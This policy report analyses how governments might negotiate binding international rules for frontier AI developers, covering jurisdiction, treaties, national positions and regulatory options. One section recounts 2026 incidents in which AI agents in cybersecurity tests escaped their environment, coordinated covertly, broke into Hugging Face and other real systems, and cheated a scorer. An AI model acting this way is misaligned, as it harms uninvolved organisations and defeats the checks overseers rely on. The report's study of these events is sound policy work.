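# Negotiating binding international rules for developers of advanced AI

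## What binding international rules would add

Binding international rules on AI would be legal duties that governments agree among themselves and then impose on companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. As of December 2026, no treaty requires these companies to test their models. Britain, which holds the 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies, is preparing to seek an agreement there before it writes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes that leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

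### Where national law runs out

Suppose a company trains a model in the United States, runs it on rented servers in Japan and sells access to a hospital in France. Each of the three countries has only partial control over the model.

The United States has the most control, because the company's staff, offices and records are there. In the summer of 2026, the American developer Anthropic suspended two of its Claude models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A French hospital relying on one of those models would have lost access to it without having any say. American officials have much less practical control over how the hospital uses the model day to day, or over a copy that someone abroad has already downloaded.

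Japan could regulate the data centre and order its operator to switch the machines off, but the company could then move the service to servers abroad. Britain's government made a similar point when members of the House of Lords proposed a "kill switch", a last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", since blocking access at home would not stop people building or misusing systems elsewhere.

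France, as a member of the European Union, has the law with the longest reach on paper. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever that company is based, and also foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the Union. But European officials cannot enter a laboratory in California, so their leverage depends largely on the developer's wish to keep selling in Europe. The same article excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though it does cover testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European regulator therefore has the least authority while a developer is building a model and finding out what it can do, which is when the trouble of 2026 began.

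### From training to use

A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data. This produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. The developer then trains it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Sometimes a model gets the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

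A developer can release a finished model as an online service, keeping the weights on servers it controls, so that it can watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download, run and change the model, and the developer cannot recall it. This difference affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while it was investigating a break-in in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models its staff first tried blocked their requests because the safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. This avoided the hosted services' filters, as it would have for an attacker.

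People increasingly use these models as agents. They connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, give it a goal, and leave it to choose and carry out the steps, sometimes for hours or days.

A **developer** trains a model and decides how to release it. A **modifier** changes another developer's model, for example by training it further. A **deployer** puts a model into a product, a service or an internal process, and an **end user** uses the result. In the example above, the hospital is a deployer and a patient who consults its chatbot is an end user. A software firm that retrained the model on medical records before selling it to the hospital would be a modifier. Modifiers, deployers and end users are all "downstream" of the developer. The EU's Act uses the word "provider" for the developer, and also for a company that has someone else build a model and then markets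 it under its own name. One company can hold two roles at once. For example, a developer that uses its own model internally is also a deployer.

People are already discussing how to divide responsibility among these groups. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III and executives from several AI companies launched the Dumfries House Principles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one of the principles: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." Few would object to this principle, but it does not specify the proportions, and its backers did not design the principles as the basis for regulation.

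### What "binding" means

A rule is binding if breaking it has legal consequences, such as a fine, a court order or a claim by one state against another. Much of what people call AI governance is not binding in this sense.

Voluntary pledges can leave a company to judge its own compliance. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk level in its safety policy, until it can build better controls. OpenAI wrote that threshold and decides for itself whether a model has reached it. After one of its models took part in the Hugging Face break-in, several outside experts thought the company might have crossed the threshold, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI did later hold back its largest planned training run, so its promise of caution was not empty.

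A summit declaration is a promise by governments, and the usual consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. It can still have lasting effects. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, traces his country's AI Security Institute, the first government body of its kind, to the commitments states made at Bletchley Park in 2023. Other declarations have less effect. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls a joint statement on frontier models by 20 countries and the EU "just a call to action".

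National law is binding, as Anthropic found when the export controls applied to its models. Its weakness, as the hospital example shows, is that each state can enforce its law only against people and property within its reach.

A treaty applies first to states. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the standard rulebook, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document called a compact could therefore be a treaty or a declaration, depending on what the states intend and write. A state becomes a "party" once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention obliges parties to carry out the treaty in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

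Companies are not normally parties to treaties, so a treaty's duties have to be applied to them through national law. Governments negotiate a text that might, for example, require testing before release. Each state formally consents by ratifying it. Where existing law falls short, the legislature passes a statute that puts the duty on developers, gives a regulator the power to inspect them and sets penalties. A developer that skips the test then breaks the statute and answers to its own country's regulator. If the state fails to pass or enforce the statute, it breaches the treaty and the other parties can hold it responsible.

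In the hospital example, if the United States, Japan and France had all joined such a treaty, an American inspector could enter the American laboratory, and France would have a legal complaint against the United States if nobody did. France could send its own inspector only if the treaty provided for one. The treaty would not bind a "third State", the convention's term for a country that has not joined, without that country's consent, so a developer could train its next model in one that had not consented.

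Some of the demand for common rules comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the employees turned to government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, while a verifiable rule that applies to everyone at the same time removes that disadvantage. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) took the same position, saying that a company can choose to be cautious on its own but that pacing the whole field requires verifiable coordination between government and industry.

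### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had left off many of the safeguards used in its public products. The test environment was supposed to have no open route to the internet, but the agents found one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and then into Hugging Face, and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that they had also used other people's accounts on four further services.

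An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. An independent inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, although they were supposed to work separately, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

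No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The test contained 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another came from that unsolved group. Most agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating. The inquiry found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the cheating would pass as honest work. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

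Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. Neither it nor OpenAI knew then whose model was responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI began investigating after an internal alert on 19 July and traced the attack to its own agents a day later. One of its teams had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what those signs meant.

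OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, so the models reached these systems without breaking out of the environment. One model attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the affected organisations,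 and neither had noticed anything.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models had believed they were in an exercise. On 9 September it conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had been reckless and had tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had originally stopped by itself continued in most of its replays. A regulator that had only the company's first report would have relied on the milder account for nearly six weeks.

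Several things limited the damage. Hugging Face's security team shut out the intruders and found no tampering with the models that the public downloads. The software registry's automatic defences removed the harmful package after about an hour. Anthropic's agents each worked alone, stuck to their assigned exercise and did not try to hide what they had done, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part. Ordinary product safeguards would also have helped a great deal. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

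On 7 September the British government gave Parliament its interpretation of these events and of an incident in the AI Security Institute's own testing. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, stressed that every case arose in testing or development, and that existing good practice in security and monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He added that the affected organisations had all met their own jurisdictions' cyber security standards. He concluded that, because companies develop and deploy these systems across borders, "no country can address them alone".

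The incidents support that conclusion less well than he implied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face are all headquartered in the United States, so American law alone could have required the missing precautions. His remark about the victims supports his case better. They had met their local standards and the agents still got in, so the victims' safety depended on how carefully a laboratory ran its tests. A British hospital or bank in the same position would depend on a laboratory that Parliament cannot inspect. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, so the number of laboratories is likely to grow.

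A government that wants binding rules has to decide how to evaluate developers, including what to test, when to test it, and whose results to trust. It also needs a way to hold downstream actors accountable, for instance when a modifier removes a safeguard or a deployer gives an agent more freedom than the job requires. It must also consider why states have not already agreed. Any British plan needs the support of the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), and neither country is obliged to sign.

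## Finding out what other governments will accept

Before a government drafts a treaty, or even a list of shared principles, it needs to know what the others would sign. Most of the evidence is public, but its value varies. When two governments publish the same commitment, each can hold the other to it. A prepared speech usually reflects settled policy, while a remark to reporters may reflect only what the speaker thought that day, and officials can quietly drop it afterwards.

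### What states have already signed

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ended with a declaration signed by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and by the European Union. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but they did not promise to require anything of developers.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further, saying that their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test models, would share evaluation data and work towards compatible testing guidelines, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. They also listed factors that might count in judging a model's risk, such as its capabilities, its safeguards and foreseeable misuse. China, one of the two countries whose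 support matters most, did not sign this text, which came closer than any other summit text to a common testing standard.

Governments then lost interest in safety for a while. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes a turn towards innovation, national self-reliance and competition. The G7 leaders who met in Canada in June 2025 issued a statement about AI and prosperity, and hardly discussed the governance of the leading models. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The summits changed their names too. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and Delhi hosted an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration.

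In 2025 the UN General Assembly separately created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can discuss rules at the dialogue, but they have not given it a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In September the panel released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged the frontier laboratories to contribute to the panel's work, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

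### The United States

Donald Trump's administration opposes international governance of AI and has said so in prepared speeches. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). That week his science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to The Irish Times, Kratsios applied this to other forums as well as the Security Council. This matters for Britain because the G20 is one of those other forums.

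Trump usually argues that regulation would hold back American companies and help China take the lead. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump told reporters he would rather not cooperate more deeply: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press (2026). The White House's accord with American AI companies is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty that other governments could copy into a treaty.

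The United States still does some work on AI safety. It has its own public body for testing models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Associated Press puts the center's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The United States also belongs to an international network of such bodies, which Britain chairs. On the day of Trump's UN speech, Burnham announced an AI alliance with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). American officials will apparently share technical work and security information with countries they choose, but they object to a body in which other states could set rules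 for American companies.

Trump's tone changed somewhat in November. At a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", according to VOA. On 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) points out that he did not say what the guardrails would be, who would negotiate them or when. If he meant it, he has moved towards a bilateral deal with China, which is consistent with everything he said against global rules in September.

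Other American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Foreign governments cannot negotiate with her, but they should talk to members of both parties because any agreement reached in 2027 would still need support in Washington after Trump leaves office.

### China

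China openly supports a role for the UN. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He wanted countries to coordinate their development strategies and technical standards as well as their rules.

A "consensus-based" framework would let China block any rule it disliked, because a text passes by consensus only if no state objects. Fu did not say whether the framework should impose legal duties on developers or let foreign evaluators into Chinese companies. The United States and China openly disagree about the forum, but China's view of the duties is still largely unknown.

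Fu also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, referring to Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. A group of Western states that wrote rules first and invited China to join later would probably draw the same complaint. China has also been gathering its own partners. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026).

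Chinese officials have offered nothing on slowing AI development. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, and in Washington he said that China and the United States had the "capability and responsibility" to develop and manage it for good. He also urged them to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. Chinese commentators expected the United States to use the AI talks to tighten its controls on Chinese development, and argued that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A proposal to limit the pace of frontier AI would meet the same suspicion if it came from the United States or a close ally.

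Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi's public remarks that week were more cautious, so a negotiator should get China's position directly from the Chinese government.

### The US–China talks

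In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but hardly any cooperation on AI followed. Trump and Xi agreed to open an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had said a few days earlier that the two sides would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

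In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides issued written accounts listing the same two results. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a direct channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua, the official Chinese news agency, gave the same month in *Urgent* (2026) but kept the term "artificial intelligence" where the Americans wrote "super intelligence".

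The match makes these the firmest commitments the two countries have made to each other on frontier AI, but they are modest. Exchanging views doesn't oblige either country to change anything, and the two have only agreed to establish a channel. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the September steps were important, because working groups can stop a dispute from escalating.

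A hotline between capitals depends on developers having a duty to report quickly to their own governments. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face had made it public. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had warned the US government.

In prepared remarks to an American audience on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most specific American statement on the subject, and it extends the talks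 from emergencies to routine testing. It remains one government's expectation, however, and the September accounts mention no exchange of testing methods.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump announced the joint guardrails the next day. VOA reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but that neither government put this into a written statement after the talks.

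Xi's remarks on human control are consistent with Bessent's claim, but they are general and do not mention the armed forces. Until Beijing confirms the military understanding or the guardrails, a third government should treat both as unconfirmed and ask each side about them in private. It can treat the dialogue and the incident channel as agreed, and the exchange of testing methods as something Washington says it wants.

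The talks have also continued during a dispute over technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department placed new limits on the remote use of some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, Global Times reports. The presidents will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

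### The Norwegian and Finnish Call

While the United States and China held talks, a group of smaller and middle-sized states set out a more ambitious programme. On 21 September, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched a joint statement at UN headquarters. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains one demand for each of three audiences.

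Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's capabilities cross a set threshold. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

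The wording leaves much open. The signatories direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies but do not say which authority would make it mandatory. They ask states to "explore" an institution but do not commit to founding one. They name no thresholds, and if a model crossed one, states would meet but would have no stated power to stop anything. As the Hindustan Times (2026) notes, governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

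The Call's main remedy, a duty to test AI systems before deployment, also does not fully address the events behind it. Its signatories cite AI systems that got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. In the summer 2026 cases, the agents did this during pre-release tests, so a duty to test would not have prevented those cases unless it included rules for running the tests safely.

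Twenty-two leaders signed the statement at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not sign. Ursula von der Leyen's signature for the European Commission does not commit the governments of its member states. The statement remains open for others to sign.

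The G20 is a useful comparison for a British negotiator. Five of its 19 member countries were on the list at launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. A proposal based on the Call would therefore start with a minority of the G20 and without either of the two countries that matter most. It would also start with countries from a broad range of regions, making it harder for opponents to dismiss the idea as a European project.

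Singapore has gone further than the Call. On 27 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", modelled on the UN's approach to climate change. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Balakrishnan did not offer a draft, but he added that an international institution might be needed to set common technical standards, as existing bodies do in other fields.

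### Britain's position

Britain is trying to build its own agreement, and its public record shows how a government's position can harden within weeks. On 11 September Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, asked what talks ministers were holding with other governments about an international regulatory approach to superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He wrote that existing British regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute shares information about frontier models with its foreign counterparts. He also mentioned the network of testing bodies that Britain chairs, but did not mention any talks about binding rules.

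He did not mention the G20 either, although Burnham had announced a plan for it at the UN six days earlier. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports that Burnham said Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". The Foreign Office may simply not have updated its answer after the prime minister's announcement. A foreign diplomat who read only the written answer would have concluded that Britain wanted to share research and keep regulation domestic.

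Burnham gave more detail to a committee of MPs on 30 November, relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute said it was highly uncertain but believed that AI could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It wrote of current safety techniques that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.

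Burnham asked for international agreement on four safeguards, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

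Like the Norwegian and Finnish Call, the list includes incident reports and independent checks. It is softer on testing, because it does not demand mandatory testing before release, and it proposes no new institution. That could make it easier for the US government to accept. It also means that states could endorse all four safeguards while disagreeing about whether a developer must do anything. For example, "Independent experts can check" might mean a legal right of entry or an invitation that the company can withdraw.

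Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt these ideas as the Manchester Compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In his account, small working groups agreed on principles and each country then implemented them. If the Compact follows that pattern, the agreement itself would probably be political, and the binding rules would come from each country's own law.

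This also helps explain why his government wants an international agreement before it writes a domestic AI bill. A British law passed first might use definitions and thresholds that other countries later reject, and Parliament would then have to amend it. But waiting also weakens Britain's negotiating position, because it will be asking others to impose duties on developers that it has not imposed itself, whereas the EU can point to a law already in force. The wait could be long, since the summit is almost a year away and national laws would come after it. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

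People close to the British government describe a plan that is still loose. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico, few people know what form the Compact will take, and one senior figure spoke of something close to a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree sooner than the whole G20. But if the United States and China stayed out, its rules would reach the leading developers only as a condition of access to members' markets, as the EU's already do.

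The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit, where Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump. Those details should show whether Britain intends "independent experts can check" to be a duty. Politico's sources expect Burnham to begin private talks in Miami, aimed at a wider agreement a year later, but not to make a substantial move there. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which gives governments without their own testing body a practical reason to take part.

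### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

The developers' positions matter because governments often hesitate to regulate an industry they expect to resist. Anthropic has asked for more than any of these governments has offered. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation. According to IBTimes UK, they include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. The last is consistent with the company's August statement on pacing.

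OpenAI's clearest request for international control is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of its leaders, suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect systems above a certain capability or computing power, require audits and restrict their deployment. They also raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the employees' statement of July 2026, but one executive's signature does not commit the company.

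A government should welcome this support but be careful with it. Established developers can afford audits that a new competitor might struggle to pay for, so they may favour rules that also protect their lead. A company that supports independent evaluation in principle may still fight hard over which evaluators get access and what they can publish.

### Comparing the positions

The table shows what governments had said on five questions by early December 2026. "Not stated" means that the government's public statements described above leave the point open, not that the government would refuse.

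| Government | Binding duties on developers | Independent testing | A UN role | Verification | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes global regulation; Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" with China | Expects to exchange testing methods with China; proposes no duty | Rejects UN governance of AI | Not stated | Opposes |
| China | Wants a "consensus-based" framework; legal force not stated | Not stated | Supports | Not stated | Offers none; objects to American chip controls |
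| Britain | Wants shared principles that each country puts into effect; legal force not stated | Supports checks by independent experts | Is working through the G20 | Wants experts to check developers; checks between states not stated | Proposes none |
| Signatories of the Call | Want mandatory testing before release; enforcing authority not stated | Support, with enough access for evaluators | Want UN members to explore a new institution | Support, through that institution | Propose none; states would meet when a model crosses a threshold |
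| Singapore (also a signatory) | Wants to explore a UN framework convention | Supports, as a signatory | Supports | Supports, as a signatory | Proposes none |

No government in the table proposes a limit on pace, although Anthropic's chief executive has asked for one. China's row has the most gaps, so a negotiator would learn more from private talks with Beijing than from another round of public statements by states that already agree.

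The positions are closest on incident reports, which the five questions leave out. The United States and China have agreed in writing to a channel for these reports, the signatories of the Call want governments to share them, and Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly. These arrangements differ, because a warning between two rivals can stay secret, while a shared system would let a third country learn that a model had attacked a company on its territory. Britain could ask Washington and Beijing whether they would open their channel to others. Their answers would partly show how much further either is willing to go.

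## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A drafter has to decide what a rule requires and which developers and models it covers. Even a simple duty to report incidents has to specify who must report. The two choices affect each other, because covering too many companies does more harm when the rule is stricter. An overly broad disclosure rule makes some companies waste time on paperwork, while an overly broad ban turns ordinary engineering work into a crime.

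### Disclosure, testing and licences

Disclosure is the lightest option, and California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is an example. The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. This makes the company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement, according to the California Assembly (2025).

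Disclosure has fairly broad support. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. OpenAI had also opposed it, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may leave people exposed, so it should first make companies produce evidence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

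However, the evidence depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or harm from such a catastrophe. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if it was of the fourth kind. Drafters who want early warnings should require developers to report near misses too.

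A testing duty goes further, because the developer must produce results even if its own policy does not call for them. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate models that it classes as posing "systemic risk", including by attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. The Norwegian and Finnish Call asks for mandatory testing worldwide, with independent evaluators. But unless the rule also sets a pass mark, a developer can report a bad result and release the model anyway.

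Under a licence, the developer has to wait for an authority's permission. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society campaign launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, suggests that national regulators could license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

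How hard it is to get a licence depends on the standard of proof. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the AI policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, argues that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will not cross a forbidden line. It compares them to the operator of a nuclear plant, who must show a very low chance of failure before switching it on. The article concedes that the makers of many current language models probably could not do this. Requiring a licence on those terms would in practice ban such models until somebody found a better method of proof. Drafters who want companies to be able to get a licence have to accept weaker evidence, such as test results, and admit that some risk remains.

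### Bans and red lines

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026, would ban some development altogether. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks and that the bill was unlikely to become law.

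The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes this definition, which also appears in *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that the campaign group ControlAI wrote and published. The draft lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

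This definition names the outcome people fear, but no official could safely test for it directly. The draft therefore also restricts what it calls precursors, and lists four: skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against material improvements in any of these skills. If a developer's work produced such an improvement, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had been reckless. The draft gives no figure for computing power.

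The draft would also ban automated AI research, defined as research in which an AI system shapes the aims or methods without a person approving each important stage beforehand. According to 10 Downing Street, AI development may soon work this way, in which case the ban would affect ordinary frontier work well before anyone built a superintelligence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. These offences would apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, but the draft would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

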